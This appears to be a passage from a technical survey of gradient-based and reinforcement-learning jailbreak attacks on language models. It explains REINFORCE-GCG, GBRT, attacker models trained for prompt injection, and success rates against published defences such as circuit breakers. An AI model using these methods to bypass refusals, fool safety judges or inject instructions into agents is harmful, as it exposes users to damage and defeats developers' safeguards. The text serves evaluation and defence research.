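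Near-binary scores also make the search harder. A flat refusal might score 0.001 and a response that nearly complies 0.003, a difference too small to guide the search much. Geisler and colleagues therefore have the judge score the beginnings of responses as well as the full text in their version of GCG. If a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, its beginning may score well even though the whole response fails, and the search can use that score to improve the prompt. The extra scoring adds little to the computing time, most of which goes into comparing candidate prompts. The benefit is limited because the judge often gives very short beginnings a score of zero. Rewarding harmful beginnings also departs from the calibration argument, since the objective can now reward responses that are harmless as a whole.

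A graded judge would give guidance of another kind. *DARWIN* (2026), a framework for testing and protecting models, scores responses with the StrongREJECT rubric:

$$h = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and how convincing the response is on a scale from 1 to 5. A response that isn't a refusal and is rated 2 on both scales scores 0.25, and raising either rating by one point adds 0.125. A score of 0.5 means moderately useful help rather than an even chance of harm. With such a judge, the attack therefore maximises an average grade, which is a sensible aim but is no longer the probability of a harmful response.

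### Harm and the judge's verdict

A search that maximises a judge's score may find responses that deceive the judge instead of responses that do harm. The calibration argument shows where this can happen. Without assuming calibration,

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(H \mid x, \tilde{x}) + \mathbb{E}\big[R(y, x) - P(H \mid y, x)\big],$$

where the second term is the judge's average error on the responses to this prompt. The search can raise the total by raising either term. Even a judge whose errors cancel on ordinary text is at risk, because the search compares a great many prompts and tends to keep those on which the judge errs upwards. The affirmative loss uses no judge, so with that loss a judge's mistakes distort only the final count of successes and not the search.

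Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's shortcomings affect their objective. They reply that they saw no systematic problems in randomly chosen examples of successful attacks, which they print in an appendix, and that judges will probably keep improving, which would improve the attack too. The first reply is fairly weak because the appendix prints few examples, shows only the first lines of each response, and includes only attacks that the judge had already counted as successes.

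Another appendix has a better test, because the PGD version of the attack used different judges for the reward and the evaluation. HarmBench's smaller judge, which uses Mistral 7B, provided the reward, and its main judge, which uses Llama 2 13B, provided the final verdict. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each judge classified as successful when given 128 tokens of the response.

| Model | Affirmative: reward judge | Affirmative: test judge | REINFORCE: reward judge | REINFORCE: test judge |
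|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 66 | 58 | 96 | 70 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 52 | 54 | 93 | 77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 19 | 26 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 | 55 | 60 | 48 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 84 | 80 | 97 | 90 |

With the affirmative loss, which does not use the reward judge, the average success rate was 3 points higher under the reward judge than under the test judge. When the attack optimised the reward judge's score, the average gap grew to about 13 points, and it was wider for every model. This would be expected if the search partly exploits the reward judge's mistakes. At this response length, the average gain over the affirmative loss was about half as large under the test judge as under the reward judge. On Llama 3, the success rate under the test judge was even lower than with the affirmative loss.

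The other half of the gain remains, so the attack does more than fool one judge. The judges also agree better when the test judge reads 512 tokens, perhaps because a response that has only begun to comply has time to become harmful. But both judges come from HarmBench and may share errors that comparing them cannot reveal. In the GCG version, the same judge supplied both the reward and the final verdict, so the success rates give no independent evidence that the attack does more than fool that judge.

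Hoping for better judges is reasonable, but *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a more accurate evaluator could also help attackers by giving them more precise feedback on which responses would work in reality. Until judges agree more closely, results will depend on which judge is used. *HarmProfile* (2026), which compares the harmful output of leading models, acknowledges that a different scorer could change its rankings.

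### Mean, mode and best of n

Geisler and colleagues summarise the distribution of responses by its expected harmfulness because an expectation is simple to optimise and easy to interpret, though they note that other statistics are possible. Two alternatives that matter in practice are the harmfulness of the most likely response and the highest harmfulness in a batch of sampled responses.

Researchers who score one greedy response per prompt are approximately measuring the mode, so the invented prompt B could count as a failed attack despite its 30 per cent chance of harm. Conversely, a harmful greedy response does not imply that random samples will be harmful. The mode is also unstable, because a small change to the prompt can change the first token of the greedy response and therefore everything after it.

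The attack is a compromise between the mean and the mode. Geisler and colleagues choose the final prompt with a modified loss that heavily penalises any prompt whose greedy response is harmless. They say they avoided, as far as possible, design choices that help only because the evaluation is greedy. The modified loss fits that evaluation closely, though they justify it as a way to get a stable result from very few samples.

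The third summary suits an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each response is harmful with probability $p$ and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples is harmful is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

The chance of at least one harmful response in $n$ samples rises with $p$, the chance that a single response is harmful, for every $n$. For a single request and a yes/no score, the mean and the best of $n$ therefore rank all prompts in the same order, and a search that maximises one also maximises the other. But the same increase in $p$ can change them by different amounts. Raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.01 to the mean but raises the chance of a harmful response in 50 samples from about 39 to 64 per cent. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds as much to the mean and practically nothing to the best of 50.

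That difference matters when one suffix is used for several requests. Suppose suffix 1 produces harmful responses half the time on one request and never on another, while suffix 2 produces them 20 per cent of the time on both. Suffix 1 has the higher mean over the two requests, 0.25 against 0.20, but with 50 samples for each request it succeeds on only one, while suffix 2 almost certainly succeeds on both.

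The two summaries can also disagree about a single request if responses can be partly harmful. For example, every response to prompt C might score 0.4, while prompt D produces a response that scores 1.0 in 5 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise.

| | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Expected highest score in 10 samples | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Expected highest score in 50 samples | 0.40 | 0.92 |

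The rubric in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) shows what these numbers mean. On its continuous scale from 0 to 1, scores between 0.3 and 0.6 describe mixed answers with incomplete or partially enabling details, and scores above 0.9 describe detailed, highly actionable guidance. A single response to prompt C is more harmful on average, but 50 responses to prompt D will probably include a fully harmful one, which C never produces. D overtakes C at about the tenth sample. A search that maximises the mean would discard D, but some newer objectives directly target such rare responses.

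The choice of judge, like the choice of summary, can determine whether C or D is favoured. A yes/no judge with a threshold of 0.5 would count every response to C as harmless and 5 per cent of the responses to D as harmful, so the mean would then favour D as well.

### "Expected Harm" as severity times execution

A similar name has since come into use for a different quantity. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, define the term as

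$$\text{Expected Harm} = \text{Severity} \times \Pr(\text{Execution} \mid \text{Model Response}).$$

Severity is the damage that would result if a user carried out the instructions. The second factor is the chance that the user could carry them out, which falls as they require more money, expertise and equipment. A language model rates both severity and these requirements on short numerical scales, and people checked the ratings of the requirements. Xu, Wang and colleagues cite both this work and Geisler and colleagues for the idea of averaging harmfulness over all possible responses, but the formula contains no such average. The probability in it is the chance that a user could act on an answer the model has already given.

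The two notions can be combined. If $S(x)$ is the severity of the request, the expected damage from a prompt would be

$$S(x) \sum_y P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, \Pr(\text{Execution} \mid y).$$

For a single request, $S(x)$ is constant, so it cannot change which prompt is best. The execution term could, by favouring responses that an ordinary person could follow. But Chen and colleagues rate the cost of requests, not of individual responses, so their measurements cannot distinguish between two prompts for the same request either. Their work does give a reason to weight some requests more heavily than others when summarising a model's robustness.

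Their data suggest this weighting could matter. In tests of a gpt-oss model on Sorry-Bench requests, the success rate at the middle severity level fell from 34.4 per cent for the requests that were easiest to carry out to zero for the hardest. Chen and colleagues also found that harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations were easier to carry out than those in four common benchmarks, including HarmBench. An unweighted success rate on such a benchmark may therefore understate the risk from common, easily executed requests.

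They also compared ordinary success rates with a separate measure of usefulness, based on whether a response contains specific, actionable information. On Llama 3.2 3B, GCG had a success rate of 48.3 per cent on one benchmark, but none of the responses was useful. Unaltered HarmBench requests had a success rate of zero, yet the usefulness judge accepted 35.8 per cent of the responses, presumably because an answer can be informative without being harmful. Maximising one score would therefore lead an attack towards different responses than maximising the other.

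*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, uses "expected harm" in a sense much closer to that of Geisler and colleagues. It combines a model's compliance rate and the average severity of its compliant responses. If noncompliant responses count as zero, the product of these two factors is the mean harmfulness of all responses, taken over a set of requests instead of for one adversarial prompt. *FUSE* also reports the factors separately. Prompt C would have a compliance rate of 1 and an average severity of 0.4, while prompt D would have 0.05 and 1.0. The mean alone does not show this difference between frequent, moderate harm and rare, severe harm.

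## The REINFORCE gradient with respect to a prompt

GCG and PGD need the gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt. When the objective is expected harmfulness, they can't compute this gradient by backpropagating through sampled responses, because sampling is discrete. REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) rewrites the gradient as an expectation, which can be estimated using only sampled responses, their scores and the gradients of their log-probabilities.

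### Generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. In each state, an agent takes an action, moves to a new state and may receive a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action. In text generation, the language model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. Geisler and colleagues set the reward to zero at every step except the last, when the judge scores the finished response. If later rewards are not discounted, the expected total reward from the starting state equals the expected harmfulness $\mathbb{E}[R]$.

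Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning change its weights and take the prompts as given. In an attack on a finished model, the weights stay fixed and the tester chooses only the prompt, which is the starting state. The prompt affects every action because the model reads it before generating each token. The same gradient formula applies whether the adjustable numbers are weights or parts of a prompt, as long as the probability of a response changes smoothly with them.

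In GCG and PGD, the adjustable numbers are the entries of the prompt's token vectors, which form the rows of a matrix $\tilde{X}$. If the entries can take any value between zero and one, $P(y \mid \tilde{X})$ is a smooth function of them for any fixed response $y$, so backpropagation can compute its gradient by working backwards from the output and multiplying the derivatives of successive steps.

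### The log-derivative identity

Backpropagating from the judge's score of a sampled response gives no useful gradient. Suppose the model writes token A with probability 0.6 and token B otherwise. A program can sample the token by drawing a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and writing A if $u$ is below 0.6. If $u$ is 0.3, the model still writes A when the probability of A rises to 0.601, so the score stays the same and its derivative is zero. The token changes only when the probability of A crosses $u$, where the score jumps and has no derivative. Greedy decoding has the same problem.

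The average over all values of $u$ behaves better. If A scores 0 and B scores 1, the expected score falls smoothly from 0.4 to 0.399 when the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.601. The expected reward therefore has a useful derivative even though the reward of a single sample does not. The derivation starts from the definition of the expectation:

$$\nabla_{\tilde{X}}\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \nabla_{\tilde{X}} \sum_y P(y \mid \tilde{X})\, R(y, x).$$

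The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. For a given response, $R(y, x)$ is a constant, because the judge reads only the response and the original request, so

$$\nabla_{\tilde{X}}\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y R(y, x)\, \nabla_{\tilde{X}} P(y \mid \tilde{X}).$$

If the judge read the altered prompt, the product rule would add another term. This line is correct but of little use. It still covers every possible response, and it is no longer an average that sampling could estimate, since the probabilities that weighted the responses have gone. Multiplying and dividing by $P(y \mid \tilde{X})$, which is always positive, brings them back:

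$$\nabla_{\tilde{X}}\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y P(y \mid \tilde{X})\, R(y, x)\, \frac{\nabla_{\tilde{X}} P(y \mid \tilde{X})}{P(y \mid \tilde{X})}.$$

By the chain rule, the fraction is the gradient of $\log P(y \mid \tilde{X})$. The sum is therefore an expectation:

$$\nabla_{\tilde{X}}\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid \tilde{X})}\big[R(y, x)\, \nabla_{\tilde{X}} \log P(y \mid \tilde{X})\big].$$

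The search can estimate the right-hand side from samples. It generates responses, has the judge score them, and feeds each response back into the model as fixed text to compute the gradient of that response's log-probability. This last step is the same as in the affirmative-response attack, with a sampled response in place of the standard opening. The estimate uses only the judge's score, so the judge can be any program or even a person.

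### Subtracting a baseline

An estimate based on a few samples is right on average but can be far off in a single case. Suppose a model has only two responses, A with a reward of 0.8 and B with a reward of 0.6, and that a single adjustable number $s$ sets the probability of A to the sigmoid $\sigma(s)$. At $s = 0$ both responses have probability one half. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and $-0.5$ for B, so the true gradient is

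$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times (-0.5) = 0.05.$$

An estimate from one sample is 0.40 if the sample is A and $-0.30$ if it is B. It has the wrong sign half the time, because B's reward is positive, so a step along the estimate makes B more likely even though A is better. Subtracting 0.7 from both rewards changes the estimate to $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ for A and $(-0.1) \times (-0.5) = 0.05$ for B, which is the true gradient in both cases.

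The number subtracted is called a baseline. It leaves the average estimate unchanged because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{X})\big] = b \sum_y \nabla P(y \mid \tilde{X}) = b\, \nabla \sum_y P(y \mid \tilde{X}) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

This argument requires that $b$ not depend on the sampled response whose reward it is subtracted from. A good baseline should also be close to the average reward, which is not known in advance.

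The leave-one-out baseline, which Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed in 2019, meets both requirements. For each of $K$ responses to the same prompt, the baseline is the average reward of the others, and the response receives the weight

$$w_i = R(y_i, x) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j, x).$$

The resulting method is called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) gives a formal derivation and credits Kool and colleagues with the proof that the estimator is unbiased. Other baselines include a moving average of past rewards and a separate network trained to predict the reward. *Back to Basics* (2024), which applied RLOO to training chat models from human feedback, reports that it works much better than a moving average because its baseline suits the current prompt and the current state of the model. The drawback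 is that the model must generate several responses for each prompt.

For rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the weights are as follows.

| Response | Reward | Average reward of the other two | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.15 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

The weights always sum to zero. Each response's weight depends on the other responses' rewards as well as its own, so a response with a reward of 0.2 would get a positive weight of 0.125 if the other two had scored 0.05 and 0.10.

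The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving out a response's own reward keeps the estimate exactly unbiased. Including it makes little practical difference. Subtracting the average of all three rewards, 0.4, would give 0.5, $-0.3$ and $-0.2$, which are the same weights multiplied by two thirds. In general, including the response's own reward multiplies the gradient by $(K-1)/K$ without changing its direction.

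### A signed sum of cross-entropies

The cross-entropy of a response is its negative log-probability, $\text{CE}(y \mid \tilde{X}) = -\log P(y \mid \tilde{X})$. Written as a loss to be minimised, and leaving out a constant factor that does not affect the direction, the RLOO estimate becomes

$$\ell(\tilde{X}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log P(y_i \mid \tilde{X}) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, \text{CE}(y_i \mid \tilde{X}).$$

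The search treats the weights as constants when it differentiates, as *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) does when it uses the same kind of loss to train models to reason. With the three rewards above, the loss is

$$\ell = 0.75\, \text{CE}(y_1) - 0.45\, \text{CE}(y_2) - 0.30\, \text{CE}(y_3).$$

Lowering the loss means making the first response more likely and the other two less likely. Geisler and colleagues call these the "towards" and "away" parts of the loss. The affirmative-response loss has only a "towards" part, so making a refusal less likely lowers that loss only if the probability moves to the target opening.

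RLOO gives every token in a response the same weight, although some tokens matter much more than others. If responses 1 and 2 begin with the same words and differ only later, the shared words receive both weights, for a total of only $0.75 - 0.45 = 0.30$. A model that starts to comply and then refuses would produce such a pair. Geisler and colleagues therefore assign the shared words the higher of the two rewards before computing the weights. The rewards for the shared words become 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the first two weights become 0.35 each, and the total weight rises to 0.70. This adjustment is practical and does not follow from the identity.

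The weights all vanish when the rewards are equal. Three refusals with a reward of zero give no gradient at all, and neither do three fully harmful responses. For unbiased sampling this is not a mistake, since a sample in which every response did equally well contains no evidence about which is preferable. But a search that receives a zero gradient has no direction to move in. Geisler and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant $c$ to the rewards that make up the baseline and dividing by $K$ instead of $K-1$:

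$$w_i = R(y_i, x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big(c + \sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j, x)\Big).$$

The constant acts like the reward of one more, imaginary response. It does not depend on $y_i$, so it introduces no bias. If all $K$ responses have the same reward $r$, each weight is now

$$w_i = r - \frac{c + (K-1)r}{K} = \frac{r - c}{K}.$$

The search moves away from all the responses if $r$ is below $c$ and towards all of them if $r$ is above $c$. For example, with $c = 0.2$, three refusals with a reward of 0 each receive a weight of about $-0.07$, while three responses with a reward of 1 each receive about $+0.27$. The push away from refusals is therefore weaker, and a smaller $c$ weakens it further. It also carries little information, because it steers the search away from three particular refusals without indicating what the model should write instead.

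The affirmative-response loss is the simplest case of the signed sum. If the only "sample" is the fixed opening $y^*$, its reward is 1 and there is no baseline, then

$$\ell(\tilde{X}) = \text{CE}(y^* \mid \tilde{X}) = \ell_{\text{aff}}(\tilde{X}).$$

The difference from an honest estimate lies in the sampling. Suppose a judge gave a reward of 1 to every response that begins with $y^*$ and 0 to all others. The expected reward would be $P(y^* \mid \tilde{X})$, and its gradient would be

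$$\nabla P(y^* \mid \tilde{X}) = P(y^* \mid \tilde{X})\, \nabla \log P(y^* \mid \tilde{X}).$$

The gradient of the affirmative-response loss is the same, except that it has the opposite sign and lacks the factor $P(y^* \mid \tilde{X})$. If the opening has a probability of one in a billion, random sampling will practically never produce it, but the fixed target gives a gradient from the first round that isn't scaled down by that probability. Geisler and colleagues keep some of this advantage by adding a response from outside the sampling process to their samples.

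### Where the loss enters GCG and PGD

In each round, REINFORCE-GCG has the model respond to the current prompt and the judge score the responses. The texts $y_i$ and the weights $w_i$ then stay fixed for the rest of the round. REINFORCE-GCG uses the gradient of the signed sum to propose token replacements, and the value of the same sum to choose among the resulting candidate prompts. For each candidate, the model only has to compute the likelihood of these same responses, which is far faster than generating new ones when there are many candidates per round.

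The identity justifies only the use of the gradient. It describes how the expected reward changes when the prompt changes by an infinitesimal amount, while a candidate in GCG differs from the current prompt by a whole token. For a change of any size, let $\rho_i$ be the probability of response $y_i$ under the candidate divided by its probability under the current prompt. If the responses are independent samples from the current prompt, an unbiased estimate of the change in expected reward is

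$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,(\rho_i - 1).$$

The signed sum uses $\log \rho_i$ in place of $\rho_i - 1$. The two are almost equal when the ratio is near one; for example, the logarithm of 1.05 is 0.049. They differ more for larger changes, which are common with long responses because the changes at many tokens multiply. If a candidate makes a refusal a hundred times less likely, $\rho_i - 1$ is $-0.99$ and $\log \rho_i$ is $-4.6$. If it makes the refusal ten thousand times less likely, $\rho_i - 1$ only falls to $-0.9999$, while $\log \rho_i$ doubles to $-9.2$. The loss therefore has no lower limit, unlike the affirmative-response loss, and it keeps rewarding the search for suppressing a refusal that the model would almost never give anyway.

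A candidate can therefore lower the loss sharply by moving the model from one wording of a refusal to another, which makes the old refusal very unlikely but leaves the response as harmless as before. The next round partly corrects this error, because the model then produces the new refusal and the judge gives it a low score. However, the logarithm also helps keep a single response from dominating the loss. If a harmful response becomes a thousand times more likely, $\rho_i - 1$ is 999, while the logarithm is only 6.9.

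The responses and weights change in every round, so a drop in loss from 5 to 3 between rounds does not show that the attack has improved. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is one reason they choose the final prompt with a modified loss.

The gradient matters more in REINFORCE-PGD, because it directly changes the weights that each position gives to the vocabulary. The model cannot produce the responses a user would see when its input is a mixture of tokens, so the program converts the mixture to a real prompt and generates responses to that. It then computes the gradient of the signed sum at the mixture. The log-derivative identity assumes that the responses come from the same prompt at which the gradient is taken, so here it holds only approximately. The approximation improves as the mixture gets closer to a real prompt, which the second projection in PGD encourages. The program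 also uses the same responses to score the converted prompt after each update.

### Differentiating through the model and the judge

REINFORCE uses the judge's score but learns nothing about how the score would change if the response were slightly different. Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, obtain this information by replacing sampled tokens with smooth approximations. Red teaming means deliberately looking for prompts that make a model misbehave. Their method, GBRT, relies on the Gumbel-softmax trick, which turns the probabilities $p_i$ of the tokens into weights

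$$v_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where the $g_i$ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. Picking the token with the largest $\log p_i + g_i$ would be exact sampling. The softmax function softens this choice into a mixture in which one token usually has most of the weight. Once the program has drawn the random numbers, the mixture is a smooth function of the probabilities, and gradients can pass through it.

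GBRT applies the trick to the prompt and to every token the model generates. Each soft token goes back into the model to produce the next one, and the judge scores the whole soft response. Backpropagation then runs from the judge's score through every generated token to the prompt. Statisticians call the result a pathwise gradient. It can indicate which changes to the response would raise the score, information that the score alone doesn't provide.

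This requires a differentiable judge that accepts mixtures of tokens. Wichers and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, an early Google chat model, as both the target and the judge. They also had to fix the lengths of the prompt and response in advance, and most of their searches used six tokens for the prompt and four for the response. Very little harmful advice fits into four tokens, and their experiments mostly concerned offensive remarks.

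They compared GBRT with an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, a method Perez and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each method produced 200 prompts. The table gives the percentage that were distinct and drew an unsafe response, first according to the judge that guided the search and then a larger, separate judge.

| Method | Search judge | Separate judge, reading prompt and response | Separate judge, reading response only |
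|---|---|---|---|
| GBRT | 71 | 33 | 12 |
| GBRT with a penalty for unnatural prompts | 94 | 86 | 62 |
| GBRT with a search judge that sees only the response | 24 | 42 | 57 |
| Attacker model trained by reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 12 |

The basic version of GBRT mostly exploited its judge's mistakes, since a gradient through the judge points towards those mistakes as readily as towards real harm. The separate judge rejected more than half of the apparent successes, and it rejected most of the rest when it could not see the prompt. Some of the responses were harmless text fragments paired with an offensive prompt. The attacker model showed no such drop, although its low success rate left little room for one.

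The comparison between the methods is less conclusive than it looks in the table. Wichers and colleagues ran about 500 to 1,000 trials to find good settings for each version of GBRT, but tried at most 40 combinations for the attacker model, whose training took much longer. The attacker model also wrote far more natural prompts, which human raters scored 5 out of 5 for coherence on average, compared with 2.3 for the best version of GBRT in the table. But its prompts were repetitive, and drawing 400 of them instead of 200 raised the number of distinct successes only from 22 to 24.

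Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NONTEXTUAL TARGET ATTACK*, also use the judge's gradient but avoid sending it back through the generation of the response. Their method alternates between two problems. It first takes the model's current response in the form of raw token scores, called logits, and changes these directly so that the judge rates the response as less safe. The loss for this step is

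$$-\log S(z) + \lambda\, d(z, z_0),$$

where $S$ is the judge's probability that the response is unsafe, $z$ stands for the adjusted logits, $z_0$ for the original ones, and $d$ for the difference in meaning between them. The method then holds the adjusted response fixed and changes the prompt so that the model's own logits come closer to it, measured by the squared difference. Since the judge and the model may divide text into different tokens, a conversion table translates between their vocabularies.

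Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two problems in turn gives the best possible prompt. The proof treats prompts and responses as continuous and assumes that the first step is restricted to responses that some allowed prompt can produce. The result then follows almost immediately, because the best of these responses has, by definition, a prompt that produces it. The actual method replaces this restriction with the penalty $\lambda d$, which favours responses close to the current one but cannot guarantee that any prompt produces them. The proof therefore explains the idea behind the method but does not show that the search will succeed.

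Huang and colleagues report an average success rate of 96.8 per cent after 100 rounds on requests from AdvBench, the collection that accompanied GCG, and a lead of more than 40 points over earlier gradient-based attacks. However, a limit of 100 rounds favours methods that improve quickly, and GCG normally runs several times as long. Wichers and colleagues optimised a judge's score by gradient in 2024, and Geisler and colleagues did so earlier in 2025, although Huang and colleagues describe theirs as the first gradient-based attack without a target text.

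### Training a model to write the prompts

Policy gradients can also train a second language model to write adversarial prompts. Let $\pi_\phi(\tilde{x} \mid x)$ be the probability that an attacker model with weights $\phi$ writes the prompt $\tilde{x}$ for the request $x$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\big[R(y, x)\big].$$

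The log-derivative identity applies to the joint probability of the prompt and the response, $\pi_\phi(\tilde{x} \mid x)\, P(y \mid \tilde{x})$. Its logarithm is a sum of two terms, and only one of them depends on $\phi$. The gradient is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y, x)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(\tilde{x} \mid x)\big].$$

The actions are now the tokens of the prompt, and the trainable parameters are the attacker model's weights. The gradient no longer includes the target model's probabilities, so the tester needs only the target's responses and can attack a closed system. The attacker model also tends to write fluent text, and what it learns on one request may help with another. However, the tester loses the information that white-box access provides about how each prompt token affects the response.

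Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, trained an attacker of this kind for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page make an AI agent act against its user. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a group of prompts, and each receives the weight

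$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}.$$

In reinforcement learning, such a weight is called an advantage. For the rewards 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the size of each advantage depends on which of the two usual definitions of the standard deviation the program uses. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the population version, which divides by $K$ rather than $K-1$.

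| Reward | Leave-one-out weight | GRPO, population standard deviation | GRPO, sample standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.75 | +1.40 | +1.15 |
| 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.84 | −0.69 |
| 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.56 | −0.46 |

The three columns of weights are proportional to one another, so within a single group they all give the same gradient direction. They differ in how they treat groups with different spreads of reward. If the rewards were 0.09, 0.01 and 0.02, the leave-one-out weights would be ten times smaller, while the GRPO weights would stay the same. GRPO therefore weights a group with small reward differences as heavily as one with large differences, even when the small differences are only noise in the judge's scores. If the weights had no added constant, swapping one formula for the other would change nothing within a round of GCG, because multiplying a loss by a positive number affects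 neither the ranking of the token replacements nor the choice of the best candidate. The formula matters more for an attacker model, whose parameters accumulate updates from many groups.

GRPO also gets no learning signal when all rewards are equal, because the numerator and the standard deviation are then both zero. This happens constantly in prompt injection, where an attempt either triggers the intended action or does not, and almost all early attempts fail. To address this, Chen and colleagues have another language model compare each new prompt with the best one so far and estimate which is more likely to succeed. That estimate becomes part of the reward, so two failed prompts can receive different scores, which the constant in the baseline of Geisler and colleagues does not allow. However, the reward then partly reflects a language model's prediction of what will work.

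On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle tasks such as banking and email, the trained attacker achieved its goal in 58.0 per cent of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 per cent against GPT-5 nano. The best of six fixed, hand-written attacks reached 23.6 and 1.6 per cent. Part of this gap exists because the trained attacker could learn from up to a few hundred attempts on each case, while the fixed attacks could not learn. Chen and colleagues also report that the trained attacker did better than several other automated searches given the same number of attempts.

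Nasr and colleagues used GRPO for the reinforcement-learning attacks in their study of 12 published defences. Their attacker model proposes a prompt, receives a score and tries again, while training updates its weights. Because they fitted the attack to each defence, the results below come from a mix of reinforcement learning and an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the prompts.

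| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective wording added to the prompt | 3 | Above 95 per cent on all three |
| Training against known attacks | 3 | 96 to 100 per cent |
| Separate filter that screens text | 4 | Above 90 per cent on three, 71 per cent on one |
| Hidden test that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | One bypassed in every case; 76 per cent on the other, or 95 per cent if the attacker knew how it worked |

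Reinforcement learning broke defences including circuit breakers, which train a model's internal representations to derail harmful generations. The attack on circuit breakers succeeded on every HarmBench request. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out prompts that only exploited flaws in the scoring. They warn against comparing success rates between defences, because they tested each one using the procedure from its original paper. They also chose a different attack for each defence, so the study cannot show how much of the success is due to policy gradients.

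Both studies test a defence from Meta, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The attacker of Chen and colleagues succeeded against its 70-billion-parameter version in 21.9 per cent of cases, while the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues reached 96 per cent. The two tests gave the attacker different information, and Chen and colleagues point out that the evolutionary search could read the agent's full output. Even so, a developer who had run only the weaker test would have concluded that the defence stops almost four attacks in five. On a selected set of cases, even the evolutionary search succeeded in only 69 per cent, while the more than 500 participants in an online competition together found a working attack for every case.

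## Estimating the gradient when almost every response is a refusal

The log-derivative identity lets an attacker estimate the gradient from sampled responses, but a useful estimate can require a very large number of samples. The problem is worst at the start of a search, when the prompt has hardly changed and the model refuses almost every time. This is the sparse-reward problem in reinforcement learning, where nearly all attempts receive no reward and so provide almost no information about what would work better.

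Suppose that with the current prompt 98 per cent of responses are refusals that score 0, 1.5 per cent are partly harmful and score 0.5, and 0.5 per cent are fully harmful and score 1. The expected harmfulness is

$$0.98 \times 0 + 0.015 \times 0.5 + 0.005 \times 1 = 0.0125.$$

If 98 per cent of responses are refusals, the chance that four independent samples include a non-refusal is $1 - 0.98^4$, or about 8 per cent. In the other 92 per cent of rounds, all four rewards are zero and so are the leave-one-out weights, apart from a weak push away from refusals from the added constant. It takes 35 samples to have an even chance of seeing at least one non-refusal, and 149 to have a 95 per cent chance.

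Measuring the average score takes far more samples than finding one harmful response. In this example a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.093, more than seven times the mean, and it takes 5,500 samples to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the mean. The gradient estimate is similarly noisy because it weights each response by its score. A search needs a new estimate every round, so several hundred rounds at this accuracy would take millions of responses for one request. The example also assumes a fairly high rate of harmful responses. If only one response in a million were harmful, a search that drew four samples per round would find one about every 250,000 rounds.

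### Four chosen responses

Geisler and colleagues address this by choosing most of the responses instead of sampling them. They point out that a tester, unlike most users of reinforcement learning, has a fair idea of what a successful outcome looks like before the search begins. Their loss uses up to four responses in each round.

| Response | Where it comes from | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Supplied from outside, usually the standard affirmative opening | Gives the search a direction before the model has produced anything harmful |
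| Random | Sampled from the model at a low temperature | Explores alternatives and imitates ordinary use |
| Greedy | The model's greedy response to the current prompt | Stands in for the mode of the distribution |
| Harmful | The best harmful response the model has produced so far in the search | Keeps a lucky find in the loss |

The judge tends to score short openings at zero, so the program raises the reward of the seed's original text to at least 0.5. The table shows how this affects the leave-one-out weights, omitting the small constant. The first two columns cover an early round in which the model only refuses, and the next two cover a round after it has produced a response with a reward of 1.

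| Response | Reward, early | Weight, early | Reward, later | Weight, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.5 | +0.50 | 0.5 | +0.17 |
| Random | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Greedy | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
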